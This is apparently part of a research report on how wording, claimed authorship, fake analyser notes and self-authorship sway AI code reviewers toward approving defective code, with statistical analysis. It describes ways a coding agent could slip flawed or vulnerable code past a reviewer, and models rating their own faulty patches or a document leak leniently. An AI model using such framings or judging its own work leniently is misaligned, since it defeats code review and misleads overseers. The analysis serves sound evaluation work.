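The 33% average reflects the effect of the operator's instructions, so it doesn't measure how well a coding agent could persuade a reviewer to approve its code. The parts of the experiment that resemble a submitter's own text are the author's reputation and the reported checks. For those, the recall gap is the wrong comparison, because no submitter who wants approval would write that the code failed its checks. The relevant measure for false approvals is how far the reassuring version lowers recall below the neutral level.

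The commercial models are often swayed very little. Saying that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks, the closest match to "all tests pass", lowered Claude's recall by 2.3 points and Gemini's by about the same, but did not lower GPT's. An explicit SAFE verdict lowered Claude's recall by 12 points and Gemini's by 3, but again did not lower GPT's. Crediting the code to the security engineer raised recall in all three. The sentence about delays had a larger effect, lowering each model's recall by between 18 and 21 points.

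Reassuring descriptions generally reduced recall more in the open-weight models. Llama 3.3's recall fell by 23 points, nearly half its neutral level, when the model was told that the code had passed its checks. The security-engineer description lowered Mistral's recall by 17.5 points and DeepSeek's by 13.6, but raised Qwen's by 5. A company that uses a cheap open model as its reviewer therefore has more reason to worry about descriptions than the results for these three commercial models would suggest.

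The placement of the statements in the prompt complicates the comparison. A submitter could still put a sentence about costly delays into the description, but the model would read it as a contributor's remark instead of part of its assignment, and the experiment just described doesn't show how much it would sway the model there. The statements about authors and checks were in the request itself, as though the operator vouched for them, and a model might discount them if they came from a submitter. Real tools may not make that distinction very clear, however. According to the academic reviewers who accepted the work for a 2027 security conference, CodeRabbit, PR-Agent and GitHub's Copilot code review all place contributors' text in the prompt without separating it from the code.

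### Telling a real shift from chance

Shahriar and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which suits experiments that judge the same items twice, to decide which gaps might be due to chance. Suppose an operator tests a reviewer on 200 defective changes, once with neutral wording and once with a reassuring description. The reviewer catches 140 of them both times and misses 37 both times, so those 177 changes give no evidence about the effect of the wording. The reviewer catches 18 of the other 23 only under the neutral wording and 5 only under the reassuring wording. Recall falls from 79% (158 of 200) to 72.5% (145 of 200), a gap of 6.5 points.

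If the wording made no difference, each of those 23 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test gives the probability that 23 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 5:

p = 2 × [C(23,0) + C(23,1) + … + C(23,5)] / 2²³ ≈ 0.01

C(23,k) is the number of ways to choose k out of 23, and the factor of 2 covers an equally lopsided split in the other direction. A split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in a hundred, so the operator has fairly good evidence that the description matters. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. The same 18 and 5 flips among 2,000 changes would give the same p-value, but a gap of only 0.65 percentage points.

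By McNemar's test, 133 of the experiment's 144 recall gaps were significant at the 5% level. Claude's gap of −0.7 points between the security engineer and the junior developer was not (p ≈ 0.70). Claude's verdict changed on 27 flaws. It caught 12 of them only when the junior developer was the author and 15 only when the engineer was, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

The counts don't establish Shahriar and colleagues' conclusion that the same model has two real and opposite halo effects, though it may be right. Random variation would also produce a split like 12 to 15, and McNemar's test can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only the imbalance between the two directions. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

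A later study of different models gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change by chance. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models review short programs and happened to receive two answers to 3,341 identical requests. The verdict changed in 88 cases (2.6%). At that rate, 435 snippets would produce about 11 flips, well short of Claude's 27. But the rate was much higher in doubtful cases. Of 167 objections to programs the study had labelled correct, 28 (17%) turned into approvals on a second try. Many of the PrimeVul snippets are doubtful cases for these models, so 27 flips could be mostly noise.

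Repeated runs would show whether the description affects the review. If a reviewer flags the export change in 90 of 100 runs under the plain description and in 60 of 100 under the reassuring one, the description has affected how it reviews that particular change. If it flags the change in about 75 of 100 runs under both, the flips between single runs are not evidence that the description has an effect.

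Shahriar and colleagues repeated their experiment three times, on 360 of the C and C++ snippets and without Gemini. The overall results varied between runs by about 3.3 points on average. This is a useful check on the averages, but it doesn't count flips on individual snippets. Of 42 recall gaps, 37 were clearly different from zero. The five exceptions were both author gaps for Claude, both for GPT, and GPT's gap for the passed checks.

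The evidence that GPT objects more often to a security engineer's code is weak. The effect looked reliable in the full C and C++ test, with 23 flips in that direction and 5 in the other (p ≈ 0.001). But in the repeated runs it was no longer distinguishable from zero, and it changed direction when the researchers removed most of the randomness from the model's answers. The best remaining evidence for it is the small reversals in Java and Python. The large shifts from instructions held up in all of these checks.

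### Short snippets, short answers and an older experiment

The experiment's conditions made reviewing difficult. Each model saw only one function, not the rest of the program, and had no tools. It had to reply in a fixed set of fields, including an explanation of at most ten words, and the prompt told it not to write out its thinking first. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may have limited the models' reasoning. An agent with tools could review the export change by exporting three records and counting the rows, which would make the description's claim about the bug fix irrelevant.

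The models were also bad at telling flawed code from harmless code. Under the neutral prompt, GPT 5.2 flagged 90% of the flawed C and C++ snippets and 86% of the harmless ones. A reviewer that can hardly tell the two apart is probably easier to sway with outside hints, so the results may overstate the effect of framing when the defect is easy to see. They also concern security flaws, which differ from ordinary mistakes like our missing record, partly because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the code that calls it.

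An older experiment lacks some of these weaknesses. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used ordinary wrong answers instead of security flaws, gave the models a full description of the task, and let them reason step by step before giving a verdict. They took 200 beginner-level programming-contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. They replaced the original comments with misleading ones and asked six models whether the code was correct. The models mostly date from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

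Putting the words "correct code" at the top of the file was the crudest reassurance and the most effective. It made every model more likely to accept both correct and incorrect solutions.

| Judge, on Python solutions | Wrongly accepted, no comment | Wrongly accepted, with "correct code" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 42% |

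These are false approvals caused by text that a submitter can write. In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, the model reasons soundly about the faulty code and then declares it correct anyway. So the ten-word limit can't fully explain framing effects, at least in models of that age.

A comment saying that an expert had written the code and guaranteed its correctness had much less effect than a bare assertion, which is strange, and the experiment does not explain why. The comment raised GPT-4o's false approvals on Python by only 2 points and lowered Claude's by less than one. Comments calling the author a beginner tended to make models stricter, by about 5 or 6 points on average.

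Moon and colleagues also added comments that misdescribed what the program did. These comments produced some of the largest shifts, but towards rejection. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions fell from 87% to 60%, apparently because it relied on the comment and judged that the program did the wrong task. A false description is therefore risky for a submitter if it suggests that the code doesn't do what the task required. The reassuring description of the export change avoids that risk because it presents the change as the kind of repair the project would want.

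Reviewers sometimes choose between two versions of a change instead of approving one. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested this with two small Qwen models and a GPT-based judge, attaching cues such as an appeal to authority or a label calling one candidate the refined version. The cues raised accuracy when they favoured the better candidate and lowered it, sometimes drastically, when they favoured the worse one. Even the GPT-based judge's accuracy at picking the better unit test fell from 77% to 63% when a distracting cue was added. An agent that submits several patches with self-flattering labels might gain from this, but only if the system passes the labels on to the judge.

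### Newer models

The closest follow-up to Shahriar and colleagues is *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026), which used the same PrimeVul collection and eleven model configurations, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and three versions of Qwen 3.7. Liu and Gao gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were fabricated assurances that a missing safety check was present at a particular line, or fabricated alarms that an existing check was missing. Anyone reading the function could have refuted the false notes.

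False assurances misled many of the models. DeepSeek's standard chat model identified 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Its verdict changed to match the false claim on ten functions and changed the other way on one (p = 0.012 by McNemar's test). Seven further models were tested to confirm the pattern, and detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them, with the largest drops in Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. False alarms about repaired code did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and they raised the DeepSeek chat model's accuracy from 67% to 79%.

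The models' written answers suggest a reason. When a note falsely said that a check was missing, the DeepSeek model found the check in the code and disputed the note in 80% of its answers. When a note falsely said that a check was present, it disputed the claim in only 28%. But when asked separately to verify each claim, the same model refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost as many as the false alarms. This suggests that it could have caught most of the false assurances during review but tended not to check them.

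This result is more worrying for our example than the one for SAFE labels. Unlike a SAFE label, "fixes an off-by-one error" makes a definite claim about a particular line that the reviewer could check, and these models accepted claims of that kind without checking. However, Liu and Gao introduced the notes with a statement that the analysis was exact for the function's code. The operator was vouching for the tool, so a model that believed the notes was partly doing as it was told. A coding agent's own description has no such endorsement. The size of the effect was also unstable. On a fresh set of functions, the DeepSeek model's loss shrank to 6 points and was no longer significant, while an older Qwen model that had seemed unaffected lost 11 points.

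Two null results suggest that unsupported claims from a submitter may sway AI reviewers less than they did in 2024. Liu and Gao cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which deceptive comments had no significant effect on frontier models. Its benchmark had 100 samples, so it could have missed a modest effect. In another study they cite, an agent that adapted its attack got vulnerable code past AI detectors by putting fabricated safety claims in comments. The second null result is closer to the export change. Farrag cites a 2026 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two AI judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference to their judgments.

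Farrag's own experiment shows that the operator's wording still affects the verdicts of models from November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model reviewed the same short Python and Java programs twice, once giving only a verdict and once also explaining it and proposing a fix. With the longer request, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs labeled correct, up from 10.6%. Among 2,537 pairs of verdicts on those programs, 158 changed from approval to rejection and 22 changed the other way, a difference far too large to be chance. The same change of wording had added about 19 points in the study Farrag was repeating, which used older models. Part of the increase in the newer models was legitimate, because some of the programs labeled correct had real defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, the increase was only 2.2 points.

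The six models wrongly approved 1.0% of the faulty programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also had to explain it. These were small, self-contained exercises with written requirements, and Farrag added no reassuring descriptions. But a reviewer that recognises 99 out of 100 bugs from the code leaves few doubtful cases where a submitter's description could sway it. Larger changes, where the reviewer has to guess what the author intended, are more likely to produce such cases.

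## Does framing make a reviewer miss defects or only object less?

A reassuring description could lead a reviewer to approve defective code in two ways. It might make the reviewer worse at telling defective code from sound code, for instance because the reviewer no longer checks the loop in the export change. Or the reviewer might still tell them apart as well as before but need stronger signs of trouble before it objects, so it misses more defects and raises fewer false alarms. Most of the published evidence fits the second account, though much of it comes from models that could hardly tell defective code from sound code in the first place.

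Framing can leave a defect unreported either because the reviewer misses it or because the reviewer notices it but doesn't object. The difference matters to whoever runs the reviewer, because lowering the threshold for objecting recovers only the defects the reviewer noticed.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments based on uncertain evidence, separates a reviewer's ability to tell defective changes from sound ones from its willingness to object. The theory assumes that every change raises some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that these levels follow one bell curve for sound changes and another for defective ones. Defective changes raise more suspicion on average, but the curves overlap. The reviewer objects to any change that raises more suspicion than its decision threshold.

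Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The letter c stands for the threshold's distance from the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the reviewer objects readily, and a positive c that it is reluctant to. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard formulas, which need only two rates:

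d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of defective changes and 85% of sound ones under plain descriptions. Then d′ = 1.282 − 1.036 ≈ 0.25, and c = −(1.282 + 1.036)/2 ≈ −1.16. Under reassuring descriptions, it flags 70% and 62%, which gives a d′ of 0.22 and a c of −0.41. The reassuring descriptions have mainly made the reviewer less willing to object. Its ability to tell defective changes from sound ones was already poor and has barely changed. Someone who looked only at recall, which fell by 20 percentage points, could wrongly conclude that the reviewer had lost the ability to detect a fifth of all defects.

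The reviewer in the invented example near the start of this report flagged 80% of defective changes and 20% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68. When those rates fell to 60% and 10%, d′ fell only to 1.53 while c rose from 0 to 0.51, so the reviewer had mostly raised its threshold for flagging code. If recall had fallen to 60% while the false positive rate stayed at 20%, d′ would have dropped to 1.10, a much larger loss of sensitivity.

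### Recall and false alarms moved together

Shahriar and colleagues used paired C and C++ snippets, so their data give both recall and the false-positive rate in 48 comparisons between an alarming and a reassuring version of the context. A line fitted through these comparisons has a slope of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.916 to 1.073) and an R² of 0.93. For each extra percentage point of recall under alarming text, the models wrongly flagged about one more percentage point of the harmless code. Precision, the share of flagged snippets that are flawed, stayed near one half, which is what flagging at random would achieve when half the snippets are flawed.

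Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a good example because an earlier scan result shifted its verdicts so much. I calculated its d′ and c from the published rates.

| What the prompt said about an earlier analysis | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked SAFE | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Nothing | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Marked VULNERABLE | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |

The label changed how often Claude objected and left its sensitivity where it was.

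By the same calculation, the sentence about needless delays lowered d′ in all three commercial models. The drop was about 0.15 for both GPT 5.2 and Claude, which could be chance with 435 pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.55 to about 0.2, which is harder to attribute to chance. d′ rose in three of the open-weight models, and the average change over all eight models was close to zero. So I wouldn't rule out that some framings make some models worse at the task as well as less willing to object.

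The slope near one is also weaker evidence about framing than it seems. If a reviewer can't tell flawed code from harmless code, its recall and false positive rate are nearly equal at any threshold, so they have to move together. A better reviewer wouldn't produce a slope near one. In the invented example, the reviewer's recall fell by twice as many percentage points as its false positive rate.

### What happens when there is sensitivity to lose

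The models are known to be weak on this kind of code. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested models on vulnerable functions and, separately, on the repaired versions. On 1,000 such pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions 82% of the time and got both right 11% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both in 53% of pairs, passed both in 27% and got both right in 18%. The verdicts therefore depended mostly on the code the two versions shared rather than on the repair.

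Some of the errors are due to the test itself. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that missing context can lead a model to a wrong conclusion about a function. But the models' internal activations also contained information that their verdicts didn't reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the activations of six small open models. On pairs of matched length, it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time, while the models' own verdicts did so between 50% and 57% of the time.

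Framing can barely lower a d′ of 0.25, so we need evidence from tasks that models can do, including other code review tasks. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), by Jin and Chen, asked GPT-4o whether short programs met their written requirements. On a benchmark with 533 pairs of correct and faulty programs, asking for an explanation along with the verdict cut wrongful approvals from 19 to 0 and raised wrongful rejections from 184 to 451. By my calculation, d′ was roughly 2.2 before and 2.1 after, while c went from about −0.7 to −2.1. On a smaller benchmark, d′ fell from 2.6 to 2.1, but the second figure is little more than a guess because there were no wrongful approvals. Some of the rejections counted as wrongful were also right, given the labelling errors that Farrag found.

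More recent models show the same pattern when they decide whether to refuse a request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions. Here the models could tell the two kinds of request apart, with a d′ of 2.46 under prompts that put answering first and 2.25 under prompts that put evidence first. All 13 refused more readily under a prompt that stressed refusing than under one that stressed answering. The type of prompt explained 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, and 8% of the variation in d′. However, the three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and refusing a dangerous request is quite different from finding a bug.

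These experiments varied the operator's wording, so they don't show how a submitter's text affects a capable reviewer. If it does shift the threshold, misses should increase less than in the first worked case, where a shift of 0.75 raised them from 10% to 30%. With corrected labels, Farrag's late-2026 reviewers missed 1.0% of faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of correct ones when they gave only a verdict, a d′ of about 4.1. Raising such a reviewer's threshold by the same 0.75 would increase its misses from 1% to about 6%.

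The formulas behind all these figures assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found that the widths were clearly unequal in all three. When the widths differ, a shift in the threshold alone can change the calculated d′, so small differences in d′ mean little.

The other limit is that c describes behaviour without explaining it. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* makes the point that laboratory animals' choices in a simple two-way task can't show whether a bias lies in what they perceive or in how they decide. Likewise, a reviewer might notice the shortened loop and let it pass, or the description might make all code look a little less suspicious to it, and the recall and false positive rate could be the same in both cases.

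### Objections to flaws that weren't there

A reviewer that has found a defect should be able to name it, so its explanation can help answer this question. Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine flawed snippets that GPT 5.2 passed under the neutral prompt and when told the author was a junior developer, but flagged when told the author was a security engineer. Its explanation was right for two snippets, partly right for two and clearly wrong for five.

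One of the five was a function that assumes attribute names are unique and never checks, so a file with a duplicate name crashes the program. Under the neutral prompt, GPT called the code safe. When the prompt attributed the code to the security engineer, GPT called it vulnerable, but cited a nonexistent problem with a pointer that might outlive its data.

All nine count as successes under recall, although GPT found at most four of the flaws. Recall can therefore overstate what a reviewer has found, which matters in practice because the real flaw may stay in the code. For example, an AI reviewer might object to the export change because the output file might stay open. The coding agent would then add a line to close the file, and the reviewer would be satisfied, but the loop would still drop the last record.

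Nine verdicts from one model are weak evidence, especially because this effect of the author's name on GPT didn't persist in repeated runs and each explanation was limited to ten words. Reviewers also don't always invent flaws. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to other language models that graded them. But those programs were short and came with written requirements. Verdicts that change from "vulnerable" to "safe" can't be checked this way, because a reviewer that approves code names no flaw.

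### Why defects that need reasoning moved more

In the previous section, context usually changed verdicts more on flaws that need reasoning than on flaws with a familiar pattern. The code author's reputation changed recall most for division by zero (24 points) and least for releasing the same memory twice (5 points). These figures may rest on small samples, since a flaw type needed only nine snippets to be ranked.

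Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a flaw that needs reasoning leaves the model close to its decision boundary. Under the neutral prompt, four of the models caught an average of 90.8% of the recognisable flaws and 79.2% of the harder ones. In a signal detection model, raising the threshold for reporting a flaw by half a standard deviation for both groups would lower recall to about 80% and 62%, losses of 11 and 17 points. The effects measured in earlier results were 10.5 and 16.8 points. Those effects compare alarming with reassuring text, so they aren't directly comparable with the calculated losses, but the ratio is about the same. A uniform shift in the threshold would therefore be enough to explain the larger effect on harder flaws, because more of them lie near it, even if the models don't trust context more when the code is difficult.

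This doesn't explain all the results. The author's reputation had twice the effect on the harder group, which is more than a uniform shift would produce. The sentence about delays cut recall by 27 points on recognisable flaws and 30 on the others, a smaller gap than the theory predicts for such a large shift. The sorting is also debatable, because the two people who did it disagreed about one type, race conditions (bugs that depend on the order in which parallel tasks run), which ended up in the recognisable group.

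### When a description is evidence

Some reliance on descriptions is rational, although I have so far treated a threshold that moves with the description as a fault. If the claim "all tests pass" usually comes from honest, careful submitters, a reviewer that ignores it discards useful information.

Bayes' rule shows how much the claim is worth. Suppose that 5% of changes are defective, and that submitters write "tests pass" on 90% of sound changes and 60% of defective ones. Among changes with the claim, the share that is defective is

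(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.030 / 0.885 ≈ 3.4%

The claim lowers the risk of a defect by about a third. Its absence is more informative, because 17% of changes without it (20 of every 115) are defective.

All of this depends on the difference between 90% and 60%. If the claim appeared on every change, sound or defective, the risk would stay at 5%. Training that rewards coding agents for reassuring claims would push them toward making the claim every time. If the claim appeared on every defective change but only 90% of sound ones, the risk would rise to 5.5%, and the claim should make the reviewer slightly more suspicious.

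The same reasoning gives the ideal threshold. In Locke and Robinson's account, it depends on how common each kind of case is and how harmful each kind of error is. The resulting adjustment is divided by d′, so a reviewer that learns almost nothing from the code should rely heavily on other information. The "tests pass" claim in the example multiplies the odds of a defect by two thirds, so the ideal threshold rises by ln(1.5)/d′, or about 0.41/d′. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, the rise is 0.24. For one with a d′ of 0.25, it is 1.6, more than twice the shift in the worked case.

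I doubt that every shift in the threshold is a bias. The models in the main experiment had d′ values between about zero and 0.5, so even large shifts could have been reasonable if the context had been informative. A shift in response to the sentence about delays is defensible for a different reason. The sentence came with the operator's instructions and told the model that false alarms are harmful, and the ideal threshold moves when one kind of error does more harm. A submitter who writes the same sentence in a description hasn't changed how much harm errors do to the project.

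### Bias or sensible use of context?

Shahriar and colleagues anticipate the objection and give two replies. First, false positives rose almost as much as recall did, and the models' explanations included invented flaws. If a junior author or a bad scan result had merely prompted closer inspection, the models would have found nothing wrong with harmless code. Second, a security engineer's name doesn't remove a vulnerability, yet models given reassuring context often passed flawed code that they had flagged without it.

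The first reply refutes the idea that the model inspects the code more closely, but not the Bayesian defence. Under that defence, the model assigns a higher probability to a defect and therefore objects on weaker grounds, so it would flag more harmless code too.

The second reply would also count against any reviewer that gives weight to truthful good news. Such a reviewer will miss a few more defects but raise fewer false alarms, which can be better overall. In the experiment, the reassurance carried no information because every snippet appeared under every context, but the models had no way to detect this. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that we should judge such a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. I agree, and by that standard the joint change in recall and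 false positives shows that the threshold shifted, but not that the shift was irrational.

The way the models weighted different kinds of context is better evidence of bias. In the open-weight models, describing the author's record of efficient or inefficient code changed recall on C and C++ flaws by 24 points on average, while describing the author's security experience changed it by 18. A long record of merged patches is some evidence of a programmer's ability, but it is hard to see why it should be a better guide to security flaws than a career in finding them.

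Experiments outside code review also suggest that models respond to the quality of evidence but often give it the wrong weight. Shapira and colleagues added a false claim to multiple-choice questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy, as they should. But they also followed it when a user gave no support for it, and they did so more often than when a neutral third party gave none. Hiding the answer from the user made little difference, so the models weren't simply trying to please the user.

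*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) directly compared six open models with an ideal observer. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, after a prompt that put the share of AI texts at 20% or 80%. The stated share mainly moved the models' threshold for calling a text AI-written. Before the training that turns a model into an assistant, all six reacted to the stated share less than the ideal observer would. After it, five of the six reacted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as the ideal observer, and in one model, rewording the same fact roughly halved the reaction. I wouldn't apply these numbers to code review, because the models were small, the task was unrelated, and the models' answers had become more extreme in general.

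*BASIL* (2025) makes a general version of this comparison by measuring how far a model's change of belief departs from what Bayes' rule would allow. A test for code reviewers would pair the same claim, "all tests pass", with two different project histories, one in which the claim had been a good guide to sound code and one in which submitters had written it on everything. A reviewer that uses descriptions as evidence should be more lenient only with the first history.

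The reviewer doesn't need such a history for the export change, because it can check the change by running the code. Suppose it exports three records, gets two rows, and judges that result 1,000 times more likely if the change is defective. The probability of a defect then rises from 5% to 98%. If the description also says that the tests pass, the probability is 97%, using the earlier rates of 90% and 60%. The description is therefore too weak as evidence to justify approving the change once the reviewer has seen the missing row.

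## Does a model go easier on code it wrote itself?

A model can go much easier on its own code when it reviews the code in the same conversation where it wrote it. This effect goes away if the model reviews the code in a new conversation, though it may still repeat the mistakes it made as the author. Both arrangements are common. Developers ask a coding agent to check its work before they open a pull request, and the same product often reviews the pull requests it wrote.

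### The same patch in two places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects, and rated the correctness of each patch from 0 to 10. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

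The researchers then changed where the patch appeared. In the baseline condition, the user presented the patch as a proposal in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, the patch was in the model's own last turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In our example, an agent that has just shortened the export loop would be more likely to call the change correct if the user asks "Is that right?" than if it sees the same diff in a new conversation.

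The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5, and one that rates every correct patch above every faulty one scores 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline condition, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. So the reviewer misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same response that contained it.

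This differs from most of the effects in the previous section, where context mainly moved the decision threshold. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so adding two points to every rating would leave it unchanged. Here the ratings rose more for faulty patches than for correct ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, as in the standard signal detection model, d′ fell from about 3.3 to 1.7.

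The exact figures may be unreliable. Khullar and colleagues attribute them to Claude Sonnet 4 in one place, but in the caption of the matching chart they describe GPT-5 rating its own code. An AUROC of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a reviewer that can't run the tests. The direction of the change is better supported, because ratings moved the same way in several other tasks.

In one of these tasks, the researchers planted comments in the code that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database queries from unchecked input. They kept the cases in which the model followed this advice and asked it whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve when the conversation presented the patch as its own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential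 document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 just after leaking it. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the risk of code had no consistent effect on the bias.

Moving a patch into the model's own turn biased its ratings much more than telling it who wrote the patch. In new conversations, the researchers labelled insecure patches as the model's own work, as another model's work, or not at all, and the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Deleting the author's name from a prompt would therefore do little to reduce the bias if the reviewer still has the coding conversation in its context.

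Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias, which leads people to keep investing in a failing plan because they started it. They also suggest that training models to act as coherent agents could make them judge their earlier actions favourably, but they leave the mechanism open. A lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since the same model rated the same patch lower in a new conversation.

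### Why stored examples can mislead

Developers usually test an AI reviewer on a fixed set of code written by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues call this off-policy testing. In an on-policy test, the reviewer judges code it has just generated, as a coding agent does when it checks its own work.

To separate the effects of authorship and position, the researchers inserted other models' patches into the conversation as though the reviewer had written them. With these patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the same-turn and the previous-turn format. When they paired every reviewer with every author, the inflated ratings occurred mostly where the two were the same model. Position in the conversation therefore has a large effect, but mostly when the reviewer wrote the code.

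This can mislead a team that sets an approval threshold from stored examples. Suppose the team tests a self-reviewing agent on other models' patches, finds that it rates almost no faulty patch 7 or higher, and lets it merge anything with such a rating. In use, even with the same model and prompt, the agent would rate its own faulty patches higher than it rated the stored ones, and more of them would pass.

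The pattern isn't universal. In Khullar and colleagues' stored scenarios, where an assistant handles phishing emails and malware pop-ups, ratings shifted noticeably even though the reviewer hadn't produced the actions. They didn't test the long, many-turn sessions in which coding agents now often work. After several hours, the patch may be far back in the conversation or survive only as a summary, which could weaken or strengthen the bias.

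### Preferring one's own output

Self-preference is a different tendency, in which a model favours its own output over comparable output from others. It can occur in a new conversation where nothing shows who wrote what. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), an influential study of this tendency, mostly used summaries of texts. Models rated their own summaries higher even when people judged the others equally good, and the preference grew as fine-tuning made a model better at recognising its own writing.

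A model that prefers its own work isn't biased if that work is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its output against a much weaker model's may choose its own every time and be right every time. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) add that judges are hard to compare when the same few models serve as both authors and judges, because each judge faces a different set of competitors.

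Code helps with the first problem because tests can show which output is correct. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge solutions to 177 programming problems, deciding for each of 5,685 tests whether a solution would pass it. They looked only at tests that the solution failed, and calculated the ratio of how often a judge wrongly passed its own solutions to how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 2.

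The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few errors were heavily concentrated on its own code. Four of the twelve models had ratios close to or below 1, including the largest Qwen model. A strong programmer's mistakes may be subtler than a weak one's, so the researchers also compared solutions that were similarly hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

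Pombal and colleagues call this bias, but their control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A model that misreads a problem when it writes a solution may misread it the same way when it judges that solution. It would then wrongly pass its own failures more often than other models' failures, without favouring its own code. Grouping by average difficulty doesn't remove this effect, because the model may misunderstand a problem that most judges find easy. Under either explanation, the false approval is equally harmful to the project that merges the code.

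The tendency can extend to related models. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Pombal and colleagues found family effects on code as well. A smaller model from the same developer as the model that wrote the code may therefore not be a very independent reviewer.

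### Can a model recognise its own code?

Models are bad at recognizing their own code. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models short Python programs one at a time and asked about each one, "Did you generate this code?" Each model's accuracy, averaged equally over its own code and other code, was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 attempts.

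Some models seemed better at recognising their own code when shown two programs side by side, but they were mostly choosing the longer and better documented one. As a result, models that write long programs appeared to recognise their own code, while models that write short ones did worse than chance.

The researchers also asked models which of two programs was better, without saying who wrote them. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's program 63% and 64% of the time, so Claude's extra preference for its own work was about 12 percentage points. The researchers then removed comments, docstrings (the explanations at the top of a function) and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests, but the extra preference disappeared.

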